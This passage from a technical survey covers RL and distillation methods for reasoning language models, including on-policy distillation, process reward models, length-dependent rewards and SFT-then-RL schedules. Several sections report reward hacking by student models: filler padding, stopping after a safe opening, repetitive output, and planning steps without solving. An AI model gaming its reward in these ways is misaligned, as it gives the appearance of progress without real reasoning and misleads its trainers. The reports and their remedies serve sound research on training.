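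Kaur and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the loss of checking caused the loss of accuracy. They also lacked the computing power to train on rollouts as long as those in the tests, where more of the reconsidering would have counted. Their experiment still supports Jin and colleagues' objection to showing a teacher the answer. It also suggests telling the teacher less as a compromise. Kaur and colleagues point to Cursor's coding model Composer 2.5, whose training adds a short hint to the teacher's prompt.

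### Is the reward "unhackable"?

Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behaviour. The student can reach a perfect score only by generating text as the teacher would, which is not true with a learned process reward model.

That is true of a perfect score, but students in training don't have one, and partial progress can go wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) gives a small counterexample with three possible responses. The last column here shows the result of applying its update rule once, with a step size of 0.1.

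| Response | True reward | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Student after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.063 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.386 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.552 |

The teacher's average reward is 0.325, and the student's is 0.275. The update brings the student closer to the teacher but lowers the student's average reward to about 0.256. This happens because the teacher strongly disfavours the middling response, and most of the probability taken from it goes to the bad one, which the student already wrote often. Training the student until it matches the teacher's probabilities would raise its average reward to 0.325, but a smaller student may never match them.

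In practice, student models can also raise the score without reasoning better. Wang and colleagues recorded runs in which the average advantage per token rose while accuracy fell. Some students padded their responses. If a wrong solution of 1,000 tokens has a total advantage of −200, its average is −0.2. Adding 9,000 tokens of filler to which both models assign equal probabilities raises the average to −0.02. Other students learned to write a safe opening sentence and stop, which avoids later steps where the teacher's probabilities might differ from the student's.

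Cui and colleagues studied a more extreme case, with Qwen3-4B teaching an untuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base. After training, 99.4% of the student's responses reached the limit of about 8,000 tokens and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher reached the limit only 2.1% of the time and showed no severe repetition. Even before training, the teacher had given its highest scores to the student's overlong, repetitive responses, probably because repeated text is easy to predict once it has begun, so the two models' predictions for it are similar. The student's accuracy still rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, compared with 19.6% for the teacher.

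The student can therefore exploit a teacher's scores with text the teacher would not write. A teacher that writes well may still give unreliable scores to text unlike its own. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes another version of the problem, in which the student lowered the reverse KL by narrowing its range of responses, without learning the teacher's reasoning. Forward KL was more stable in that test. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) also found the reverse-KL reward unstable in a toy experiment when the teacher spread its probability over many options.

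*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the reward more carefully, as "non-gameable relative to a fixed teacher, not unhackable". The experiments by Cui and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues count against even the claim that it is non-gameable relative to a fixed teacher, at least for the way developers usually compute it. The qualification "not unhackable" covers more ordinary failures. The student copies the teacher's bad habits, and the scores are wrong if the developer has compressed the teacher badly or forgets to exclude text that came from a tool rather than the student.

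The known remedies are simple. Cui and colleagues ignored rollouts that reached the length limit, which raised average accuracy by 3.08 points in the collapsed setting. They also found that SFT beforehand helped. Wang and colleagues limited the size of each token's advantage, which prevented the padding and early stopping in their tests.

These remedies don't help in choosing a teacher. Wang and colleagues compared four, and the strongest, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, produced the worst student, which stayed near 2% on AIME 2025. To explain this, they measured the teacher's average token score on correct rollouts minus its average on wrong ones. For the strongest teacher this difference stayed negative, so its scores pushed the student towards wrong answers. Measuring the difference before training would not have identified the best teacher, though. The teacher whose student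 finished ahead of all the others, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, also began with a negative difference, which turned positive as the student improved.

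## Learning a step-by-step reward from reasoning data

A teacher's token probabilities measure how likely the teacher is to write each token, which is only indirectly related to whether a step is right. Developers can instead train a process reward model (PRM) solely to judge steps. They usually build one by replacing a language model's last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a score.

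In the standard recipe, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes, the PRM reads a problem and a solution and predicts a label (wrong, neutral or right) at the end of each step. For a solution with steps $s_1, \dots, s_K$ and labels $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_\phi(z_k \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_k)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the PRM's parameters. This is the SFT loss with step labels in place of tokens.

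A trained PRM can rank finished answers. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained one from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and used it to pick one of 1,024 answers to each problem in MATH, the dataset from which MATH-500 is drawn. The chosen answers were correct 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote and 42.4% for a single answer.

In RL, the PRM gives a score $r_i$ to each step of a rollout, and the usual rule credits step $t$ with its own score plus all later ones:

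$$G_t = \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i$$

The discount factor $\gamma \le 1$ controls how much less weight distant steps receive. Subtracting a baseline turns $G_t$ into an advantage. Training can then make the student more likely to produce the sound steps in a rollout and less likely to produce the faulty ones.

### Where the step labels come from

Human annotators were the earliest large source of step labels. PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023, contains about 800,000 of their labels. Each label records whether a step is correct rather than whether the solution is likely to succeed. Human labels are also too slow to collect for fresh rollouts while a student is training.

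Math-Shepherd, also from 2023, replaced the labellers with sampled continuations. A step's value is the share of continuations from it that reach the right answer, so if 3 of 8 succeed, the value is 0.375. This estimate is rough, with a 95% interval for the true chance of about 0.14 to 0.69, and even 8 continuations per step means 160 for a 20-step solution. The value also depends on the model that writes the continuations, so a mistake that the model usually corrects may barely lower the value.

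A third approach needs no step labels at all. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, call their method PRIME. It uses two copies of the student's starting model. One, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays fixed. The other, $\pi_\phi$, learns to tell correct rollouts from wrong ones, and the reward for each token is

$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

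where $\beta$ is a constant, 0.05 in the experiments, and the problem $x$ is left out for brevity. Adding up the token rewards gives a score $r_\phi(y)$ for the whole rollout. If $r_o$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the scorer trains on

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,r_o \log \sigma(r_\phi(y)) - (1 - r_o)\log\left(1 - \sigma(r_\phi(y))\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts the score to a probability between 0 and 1. If the log-ratios in a rollout add up to 40, the score is 2 and the predicted chance that the answer is correct is 88%. Fitting many correctness labels requires raising the scorer's probability for tokens that occur mainly in correct rollouts and lowering it for tokens that occur mainly in wrong ones. A token whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4 gets a reward of $0.05 \times \ln 2 \approx 0.035$. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) introduced this construction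 and found that extra training on Math-Shepherd's step labels didn't improve the scorer.

In each round, the student writes four rollouts for each of 256 problems, and a program marks each rollout. PRIME drops problems that are too easy or too hard, updates the scorer on the remaining rollouts, and then updates the student with both the token rewards and the usual outcome reward. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B after a short SFT stage.

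| Training | RL steps | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Average over seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0 | 3.3 | 66.2 | 28.8 |
| Outcome reward | 240 | 20.0 | 73.2 | 36.9 |
| PRIME | 240 | 20.0 | 78.2 | 41.0 |
| PRIME | 592 | 26.7 | 79.2 | 43.9 |

PRIME matched the outcome-only run's training reward with 40% as many steps, and its final training reward was 6.9% higher. Each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, so PRIME reached the same reward in about half the time. It was still ahead by 3.7% when Cui and colleagues trained both methods for 800 steps, and by 4.4% when they sampled 16 rollouts per problem.

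PRIME's scorer learns only from marks that the outcome-only run also had, so the gain has to come from using those marks better. That fits Jia and colleagues' theorem that total rewards contain enough information to recover step rewards. Chen, Wang and Yan's *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests how this might work. They found that fully exploiting a fixed batch of rollouts from 1,000 problems takes dozens of updates, while RL software typically makes about four or fewer. But dozens of updates push a model far from its starting point and eventually damage it. So they let a copy of the student make the updates, then use the log-ratio between the copy and the original as a token reward for the original. The student ends up about as good as the copy or better, and stays much closer to its starting point.

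### Rewarding progress

A step's value measures how promising the solution looks after that step, so it includes everything the earlier steps achieved. A progress reward is only the change in value. A step that raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.6 gets a reward of 0.4, and a next step that leaves it at 0.6 gets 0. If the reward were the value itself, the second step would get 0.6, and the student could get another 0.6 for every harmless sentence it added.

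Jia and colleagues' proof that progress is a valid reward has an older relative. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out a kind of extra reward that never changes which policy is best, called potential-based shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$, the potential, that assigns a number to each situation $s$, which for a language model is the text so far. Then add to the reward of each step

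$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The best policy stays the same if $\Phi$ depends only on the state and is zero at the end of every rollout, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor already in use.

For example, suppose $\gamma = 1$ and the potential is the chance of success, which goes from 0.2 to 0.6 to 0.5 and then to 0 when the rollout ends. The extra rewards are +0.4, −0.1 and −0.5, which add up to −0.2. Any other rollout for the same problem also starts at 0.2 and ends at 0, so its extra rewards also total −0.2, however long it is and whatever values the potential takes along the way. A correct answer worth 1 then totals 0.8 and a wrong one worth 0 totals −0.2, so the difference between them is still 1.

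Because of the same cancellation, the extra rewards from step $t$ onwards add up to $-\Phi(s_t)$, so shaping is equivalent to subtracting a baseline that depends on the text so far. This makes updates less noisy but doesn't change their average direction. For this reason, Setlur and colleagues, who proposed progress rewards for language models in 2024, measure the change in a second model's chance of solving the problem rather than the student's.

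PRIME's token reward is also a difference, between the scorer's running total after a token and the total before it. At the end of a rollout, this total equals the scorer's rating of the whole response, not zero, so PRIME can change which rollout scores best, for better or worse. Cui and colleagues also tried using the running total only as a baseline, which worked much worse than using it as a reward.

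Progress is hard to measure with few samples. If 8 continuations from before a step and 8 from after it put the chance of a correct answer near 0.2 and 0.6, the difference of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.22. Most steps in a long trace change the chance by far less than this error.

### Learning the reward from expert traces

The methods so far need either step labels or a way to check answers. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward that would explain examples of expert behaviour. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) applies this to reasoning traces. A scorer learns to distinguish expert reasoning from the student model's, and the student trains to raise the score its reasoning receives. Training alternates between the two so that the scorer adapts as the student improves.

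The obvious version of this fails, because experts and students write differently and the scorer can separate them by style. The method, R-AIRL, therefore sorts the examples another way. The positive examples are the expert traces plus any student traces that reach the same answer as the expert. The negative examples are the student's other traces plus expert traces with deliberate errors, such as a changed number or a flipped sign. The scorer estimates the probability $D_\phi(y_t)$ that a token belongs to a positive example, and the reward is

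$$r_\phi(y_t) = \log D_\phi(y_t) - \log\left(1 - D_\phi(y_t)\right)$$

which is positive when the probability is above a half. In a test with Qwen2.5-3B on grade-school mathematics, sorting purely by author gave 31% accuracy, and adding the comparison of answers raised it to 56%. The planted errors hardly changed accuracy after that, though they made the scorer better at ranking answers.

Fanconi and colleagues trained the scorer at three densities: on the last token only, on every 15th token, and on every token. The table shows their results averaged over three students, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and MedReason has questions from medical exams.

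| Training | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MedReason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the expert traces | 71.1 | 49.7 | 70.8 |
| R-AIRL, last token | 85.6 | 49.1 | 71.2 |
| R-AIRL, every 15th token | 78.1 | 46.9 | 70.6 |
| R-AIRL, every token | 64.2 | 45.6 | 71.2 |
| Outcome-reward RL | 88.0 | 53.0 | 74.6 |

With the best reward density for each case, R-AIRL beat SFT in 7 of the 9 student-dataset combinations. The large gains are all on GSM8K, where expert solutions are short and written by people. Such solutions make poor targets for SFT, so the comparison there may overstate R-AIRL's advantage.

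The densest scorer was usually the worst for training. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, it gave 38.4%, compared with 85.8% for the last-token scorer. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to errors in individual token scores, which make the reward noisier. Even the densest version gives the student only one advantage per rollout, because the method averages the token rewards before GRPO compares rollouts. The experiment therefore tests how best to train a scorer but provides little evidence about assigning credit within a rollout.

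The dense scorer was good at finding mistakes, though. When a program planted one error in a correct solution, the largest drop in the Llama scorer's reward was within one token of the error 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance.

R-AIRL is meant for problems without a way to check answers, but it compares the student's answer with the expert's. Ordinary outcome-reward RL can be used wherever that comparison is possible, and it did better than R-AIRL on all three datasets. The case for R-AIRL would be stronger on tasks whose answers a program can't compare. The results also provide little evidence about long reasoning, because every version of Qwen3-4B, including the one trained by SFT, scored below 5% on AIME 2024 and 2025.

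### Why long traces are hard to mark

DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing R1 but dropped them, partly because of reward hacking. Guo and colleagues also reported that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to label as right or wrong, since automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labeling doesn't scale. They still thought PRMs were useful for ranking finished answers, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale RL.

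The second problem is worse in long traces because a wrong step can be useful. Suppose a student guesses that a sequence repeats every four terms, checks the guess, sees that it fails and then finds the true period. A human labeller would mark the guess wrong. Sampled continuations might show almost no drop in success rate, because the student usually recovers. A comparison with the final write-up would penalise the guess, because the write-up leaves it out. Cui and colleagues also object to correctness labels on the grounds that a wrong step can help by ruling out a branch of the search.

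Whether a correction helps also depends on the rest of the trace. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examines 6,000 traces that Qwen3-8B wrote for 60 AIME problems. It treats occasional backtracking as a normal part of reasoning, and larger revisions that keep recurring and cluster late in the trace as a greater concern. A scorer that evaluates one step at a time can't distinguish between these patterns.

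Even strong models disagree about which steps are wrong. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 labeled more than 60,000 steps from AIME traces. GPT-5-mini labeled 19.2% of the steps as wrong, and Claude Opus 4.7 labeled 10.1% as wrong. A typical trace has about 250 steps, so these rates amount to roughly 48 and 25 errors per trace.

Xu and colleagues then used GPT-5-mini's labels to test seven PRMs on long traces. Their measure combines a PRM's accuracy on correct steps with its accuracy on wrong ones, so random guessing scores about 50 and approving every step scores 0. The PRMs scored between 53.9 and 65.9, even with the cut-off between right and wrong tuned on the test data. One of them, an 8-billion-parameter model that IBM released in 2026, can read 128,000 tokens at once but scored only 60.6, so being able to read the whole trace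 evidently isn't enough. The steps in this test were also shorter than those most PRMs learn from, which may have lowered the PRMs' scores.

#### A student that marks its own steps

Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to judge its own reasoning by writing a short criticism and a mark of 0 or 1 after each step. The model first learns this format from GPT-5's criticisms, then trains by RL. The reward for the criticisms depends only on whether the last mark agrees with the check of the final answer. The model scored 67.4 on the same measure, slightly above the best PRM.

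They then added the marks to the student's own reward, so each step earned credit for the marks of the steps after it. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, pass@1 rose from 48.4% to 49.6%, while pass@8 fell from 67.6% to 67.1%. They conclude that this version gave no robust gain. Both changes are small for a single training run, and repeat evaluations of the same model on AIME 2024 typically differed by 2 points in pass@1 and 5.5 points in pass@8.

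This is also an unfavorable test of dense rewards, because the step scores were inaccurate. The trained model caught only 57% of the wrong steps, and here it was scoring its own reasoning. The result shows that easily obtained step scores may not help, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from accurate ones.

#### A scorer built for long traces

Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonFlux-PRM*, trained a PRM directly on long traces. To show why this was needed, they first used existing PRMs to pick 1,000 traces from the 59,000 behind s1K. A student trained on the chosen traces did worse on most tests than one trained on s1K itself. Traces chosen by Math-Shepherd's PRM gave 67.8% on MATH-500, about the same as a random choice. A 72-billion-parameter PRM did slightly better when it ignored the exploratory reasoning and read only the final write-ups, which are the kind of text PRMs are usually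 trained on.

ReasonFlux-PRM learns from three scores for each step of the reasoning:

- how similar the step's meaning is to the matching step of the final write-up
- how sound GPT-4o judges the step to be, given the problem, the earlier steps and the write-up
- how well the step follows from the one before, compared with steps from unrelated traces

The target for each step is a weighted average of its three scores, with the most weight on the highest. A false start that GPT-4o rates as sensible can therefore score well even though the write-up omits it. A fourth score covers the whole trace. GPT-4o summarises the trace's strategy, another model tries to solve the problem by following the summary, and the score is the share of its attempts that succeed.

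In RL, the PRM's overall score $\hat{r}$ joins the outcome reward:

$$r = (1-\beta)\,r_{\text{outcome}} + \beta\,\hat{r}$$

The table gives the results for two 7-billion-parameter students, averaged over 16 runs. DeepSeek had already distilled the second student from R1.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | Same, MATH-500 | R1-distilled 7B, AIME 2024 | Same, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
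| Rules only | 12.9 | 73.6 | 50.2 | 89.6 |
| With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 12.9 | 74.8 | 51.2 | 92.8 |
| With ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 16.3 | 77.2 | 54.6 | 94.8 |

The gains also appear on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, and they grew when Zou and colleagues gave the PRM more weight, up to 80% of the reward. But the PRM adds GPT-4o's judgment, which the student trained with only rule-based rewards didn't have. As in R-AIRL, GRPO receives only one combined score per rollout. That score can distinguish between two failed attempts, which a right-or-wrong mark can't, but it doesn't identify which step to change.

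### How students exploit step rewards

A PRM that ranks answers well can still ruin a training run, because training pushes the student toward whatever the PRM overrates. When each step gets its own reward, the simplest way to raise the total is to write more steps. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that students produced nonsensical text or unnecessary steps. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), the reward climbed quickly while the text became repetitive and accuracy fell. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes padding with correct but pointless steps, which is harder to catch because labeling each step correct is accurate.

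Cheng and colleagues attribute much of this to adding up the step scores. Suppose a PRM gives four steps +1, +1, −1 and +0.5. The sums from each step onwards are +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and +0.5, so the first two steps look good even though the solution went wrong, and adding another safe step at the start would earn more. In their experiments, steps that planned the approach scored higher than steps that carried it out, and the student learned to plan without ever solving the problem.

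Their method, PURE, values a solution by its worst step, as developers already do when they use a PRM to rank answers. In the example, the first three steps each get −1 and the last gets 0. Adding a safe step no longer helps. To get this behaviour from ordinary RL software, PURE rescales the scores before adding them:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

As the constant $T$ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score.

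Training collapsed almost at once when step rewards were summed. Using the minimum step reward instead, a process reward model (PRM) alone matched the performance of outcome-reward RL in about 30% of the training steps. The best model trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B combined PRM rewards with answer checks on 10% of the problems, and it averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks. The PRM was trained on PRM800K, so most of the signal came from human labels.

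Scoring a response by its minimum step reward favours short responses, because every extra step is another chance to lower the score. Cheng and colleagues found students that wrote only one step, or none, and changed the baseline so that it no longer favoured such responses. A student reasoning over hundreds of steps would face constant pressure to write less, and a false start could set the score for the whole trace even if it was useful.

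Other remedies limit how much step reward a student can accumulate. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* caps the step rewards in one method and uses only the differences between neighbouring steps' rewards in another, so most of the terms cancel, as they do in shaping. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a reward for a single hard problem whose answer is 117. The right answer gets 1, the known near miss 118 gets 0.6, and anything else gets partial credit for its steps. A response that repeats early steps to get more of that credit loses 0.3. A reward designed this way handles only the mistakes its designer anticipated.

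Keeping the scorer up to date is a more general defence. Cui and colleagues trained a scorer on 500,000 extra responses and then froze it. It was accurate at first but got steadily worse at distinguishing the student's correct rollouts from its wrong ones, while scorers that kept learning from new rollouts improved. When both kept learning, the plain copy of the student gave better results than the scorer with extra training. PRIME can update its scorer this way because it needs only outcome marks, while a PRM that learns from human labels would need new labels for every batch.

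Most of the successful methods also check the final answer in some way. Posterior-GRPO, a programming method described in the survey, counts the reward for reasoning only if the program runs correctly. The check must also be reliable. Cheng and colleagues saw runs in which a few long, highly repetitive responses happened to end in the right answer, so the checker marked them correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

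## Combining fine-tuning on traces with outcome-reward RL

DeepSeek kept the right-or-wrong reward for R1's reasoning, but first fine-tuned the model on traces to prepare it for RL. Many developers now also run SFT first and outcome-reward RL second. The SFT run with the best score doesn't always lead to the best model after RL.

### The four stages of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with RL alone. The model scored well, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, in four stages.

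1. The first stage was SFT on a few thousand long traces in a conversational style. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, some of them came from R1-Zero, and human annotators had corrected them.
2. The second was RL with GRPO. Besides correctness, it rewarded the share of words in the trace that belonged to the target language.
3. DeepSeek then sampled solutions from the stage-two model and kept the correct ones. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which it added about 200,000 on other tasks, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) recounts. SFT on this collection started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base, so the stage-two model served only as a source of data.
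4. The last stage was more RL, with answer checks for reasoning problems and learned reward models for general requests. The preference rewards came in only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

Guo and colleagues, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), tested the model after each stage.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Following instructions (IFEval) |
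|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 50.0 | 46.6 |
| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 | 71.7 |
| R1 after stage 2 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 72.0 |
| R1 after stage 3 | 78.1 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 78.1 |
| R1 after stage 4 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 83.3 |

The base model had scored 15.6% on AIME. Fine-tuning on a few thousand traces produced most of the improvement, and the first round of RL added 15 points. But the finished R1 beat R1-Zero on AIME by only about half a problem. It did worse on GPQA Diamond and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, where it scored 78.8% to R1-Zero's 88.1%. The clear gains from the longer pipeline were in programming and instruction following. Part of R1's deficit may come from the language reward, which slightly lowered performance in DeepSeek's own tests. Whatever the cause, this base model was strong enough to start RL without traces.

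### Getting the first successes

Weaker models do need the traces. In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Llama3.2-3B averaged 2.1% on mathematics tests before this training. RL alone raised its score to 3.0%. SFT on 889,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 raised it to 67.7%, and RL afterwards brought it to 70.4%.

At a 2% success rate, about 85% of groups of eight rollouts contain no correct answer, so the student learns nothing from them. SFT raises the success rate before RL begins. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech et al., 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 46,000 R1 traces, and roughly 60% of the model's rollouts were correct at the start of RL. If every problem were equally hard, only about one group of eight in 1,500 would contain no correct answer at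 that rate. RL then raised the model's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.9 to 43.7. Step-matching rewards and on-policy distillation can prepare a student for RL in the same way.

The kind of trace used for fine-tuning also affects how much RL adds. Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B separately on correct solutions to the same training problems from two teachers, one that writes long traces and one that writes short solutions. Accuracy on MATH-500 passed 70% with long traces and was still rising at 3.5 billion training tokens, but it levelled off below 55% with short solutions. RL then added more than 3 points to the models trained on long traces and almost nothing to those trained on short solutions.

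Long traces can also be built artificially, by prompting a model that normally writes short solutions to go through steps such as "clarify", "decompose" and "reflection". After SFT on these traces, RL left the student's score on TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems, at 21.0%, while it raised the score of a student trained on traces from a real long-reasoning teacher from 21.8% to 25.2%. On MATH-500, RL still raised the score by 4.2 points after SFT on the constructed traces, compared with 5.3 points after SFT on the real ones.

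RL alone works much better with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that already knows a lot of mathematics. Yeo and colleagues got an average of 41.0 over four benchmarks with RL alone, 47.3 with SFT on long traces, and 49.7 with both. About 60% of the 8.7-point gap between RL alone and the combination comes from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects besides mathematics. The RL-only run also had a limit of 4,096 tokens per response, so the comparison probably overstates what the traces contributed.

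### Rewards that depend on length

A student that has learned to write long traces may keep making them longer during RL. Yeo and colleagues first used a reward of 1 for a correct answer, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens per response. Both of their models wrote longer responses until many hit the limit before reaching an answer, and accuracy collapsed.

Their remedy was a reward that also depends on the length $L$ of the response:

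$$R = r_L + \frac{r_0 - r_L}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

The reward moves smoothly from $r_0$ for an empty response toward $r_L$ as the response's length approaches the limit $L_{\max}$. Correct and wrong answers have different values of $r_0$ and $r_L$, and a response that hits the limit gets a fixed penalty instead. For example, with a limit of 16,000 tokens, the reward might fall from 2 to 1 for correct answers and rise from −4 to 0 for wrong ones.

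| Response | 4,000 tokens | 12,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.85 | 1.15 |
| Wrong | −3.41 | −0.59 |

The reward encourages the student to be brief when it is right and to think longer when it would otherwise be wrong. This kept response lengths and training accuracy stable and improved test scores. The reward needs careful tuning, however. When Yeo and colleagues let the reward for correct answers grow with length, response length grew explosively. Responses also became longer when they lowered the reward for correct answers relative to wrong ones. They compare this to risk aversion, because the student must then be more certain of an answer before stopping is worthwhile.

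With enough training, the student model exploited the reward by repeating itself on hard questions, which lengthened its responses and reduced the penalty for a wrong answer without any further reasoning. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. A penalty for repeated phrases fixed this, shortened responses and improved scores.

The length reward is sparse, but the repetition penalty worked best when applied densely, to the repeated tokens themselves. A program can detect repetition exactly, so this penalty avoids the labelling errors found in process reward models. Yeo and colleagues also gave the two signals different discount factors. The penalty worked best when it affected only nearby tokens, while credit for a correct answer had to reach far back into the trace. With too little reach, the early steps that led to an answer received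 almost no reward, and the student abandoned approaches too quickly.

RL doesn't always make responses longer. In Limozin and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses shortened from about 5,000 tokens to about 3,700 during RL, while its accuracy rose. The model was already solving over 80% of its training problems, so it may have had less to gain from longer reasoning.

### When to stop fine-tuning

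In many companies, one team handles SFT and another handles RL, and the first team hands over the model with the best benchmark score. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) tested this practice on models of up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU-hours. For Mistral-NeMo-12B, the score after SFT kept rising for up to four passes over the data, but the score after RL stopped improving beyond two passes. Training on the shortest traces raised the SFT score faster than training on random ones, but led to a clearly lower score after RL. In one set of runs with Llama3-8B, the SFT score explained only 43% of the variation in scores after RL.

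Too much imitation narrows what the student tries. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case of this in *When RL Fails after SFT* by fine-tuning EvoLM-4B, a small open model, for either 2 or 32 passes. Entropy here measures how widely the student spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

| SFT | Entropy | Average before RL | Average after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 0.184 | 9.1 | 17.0 |
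| 32 passes | 0.024 | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 32 passes, then partly undone | Not listed | 5.4 | 17.5 |

After 32 passes, the student almost always chose the same next token, so its eight attempts were nearly identical and gave GRPO little to compare. During RL, this student had larger gradients than the other student, but its parameters moved less.

The last row comes from a repair proposed by Liu and colleagues, who averaged the overtrained model's parameters with the base model's, then reset a small number of neurons that contributed most to the overconfident predictions. Averaging alone brought the score after RL to 17.0. The student with the worst score before RL finished with the best score after it. However, EvoLM-4B is a weak model, and 32 passes at a constant learning rate is far from normal practice. In a similar test with Qwen3-8B, overtraining lowered the final average over tool-use tasks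 and multiple-choice questions only from 53.8 to 52.5.

#### Predicting the result of RL

Kang and colleagues looked for measurements that predict the final score before anyone pays for RL. One is loss on held-out traces, which rises when the student starts to memorise its training data. The other is pass@64. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers to a problem are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

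averaged over problems. A student with 2 correct answers out of 256 has a pass@1 of 0.8% on that problem but a pass@64 of 44%. Pass@64 therefore gives credit for solutions that the student writes only rarely, which RL can still reinforce.

The table gives the rank correlation between each measurement and the score after RL, where 1 means the predicted order was perfect. The first two columns compare different amounts of training on one dataset, and the last two compare different selections of traces.

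| Measured after SFT | Llama3-8B, amount | Mistral-NeMo-12B, amount | Llama3-8B, selection | Mistral-NeMo-12B, selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | Not usable | Not usable |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Held-out loss can't be used to compare different selections of traces, because part of any difference in loss comes from how much each selection differs from the held-out text. Pass@64 avoids this problem but requires generating at least 64 long responses per question. The high correlations hold among runs of the same model and don't show that either measurement can rank different models.

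#### A rule for switching

Ding and colleagues used held-out loss to set a rule for when to switch from SFT to RL. They ran RL from checkpoints saved throughout the SFT of Qwen2.5-7B, then fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores to estimate the ceiling that unlimited RL would reach. The estimated ceiling was highest when they switched while held-out loss was within 2% of its minimum. With the 889,000 traces, switching in this range rather than early raised the estimated ceiling from 80.7 to 84.0, but the SFT took ten times as much computation. On an easier dataset, the best point came slightly later, when loss was 2% to 10% above its minimum, and the ceiling fell quickly after that.

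These ceilings are extrapolations, but the rule agrees with Kang and colleagues' results. The rule conflicts with Kopiczko and colleagues' advice to keep repeating a small dataset even while held-out loss rises. That advice was for models whose training ends with SFT. If it were applied to a model that will go on to RL, SFT would probably end too late. Some repetition still helps, since in most of Kang and colleagues' experiments two passes over half the data beat one pass over all of it, even after RL.

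Ding and colleagues also found that small datasets are no longer attractive when RL follows SFT. Training Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,000 traces from s1K-1.1 raised its score to 74.1 with 2.3 exaFLOPs, while reaching the same score with the large dataset required 174.6. But further SFT on the small set brought no more improvement, whereas the large one raised the score to 77.3 before RL. The gap was far wider for Llama3.2-3B, which scored 25.0 after SFT on the small set followed by RL, compared with 70.4 when the large set was used. Across their datasets, a lower minimum held-out loss was associated with a higher ceiling (correlation −0.92).

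### Training on both at once

Instead of choosing when to switch, a developer can combine imitation and RL in one stage. Most of these methods minimise some version of

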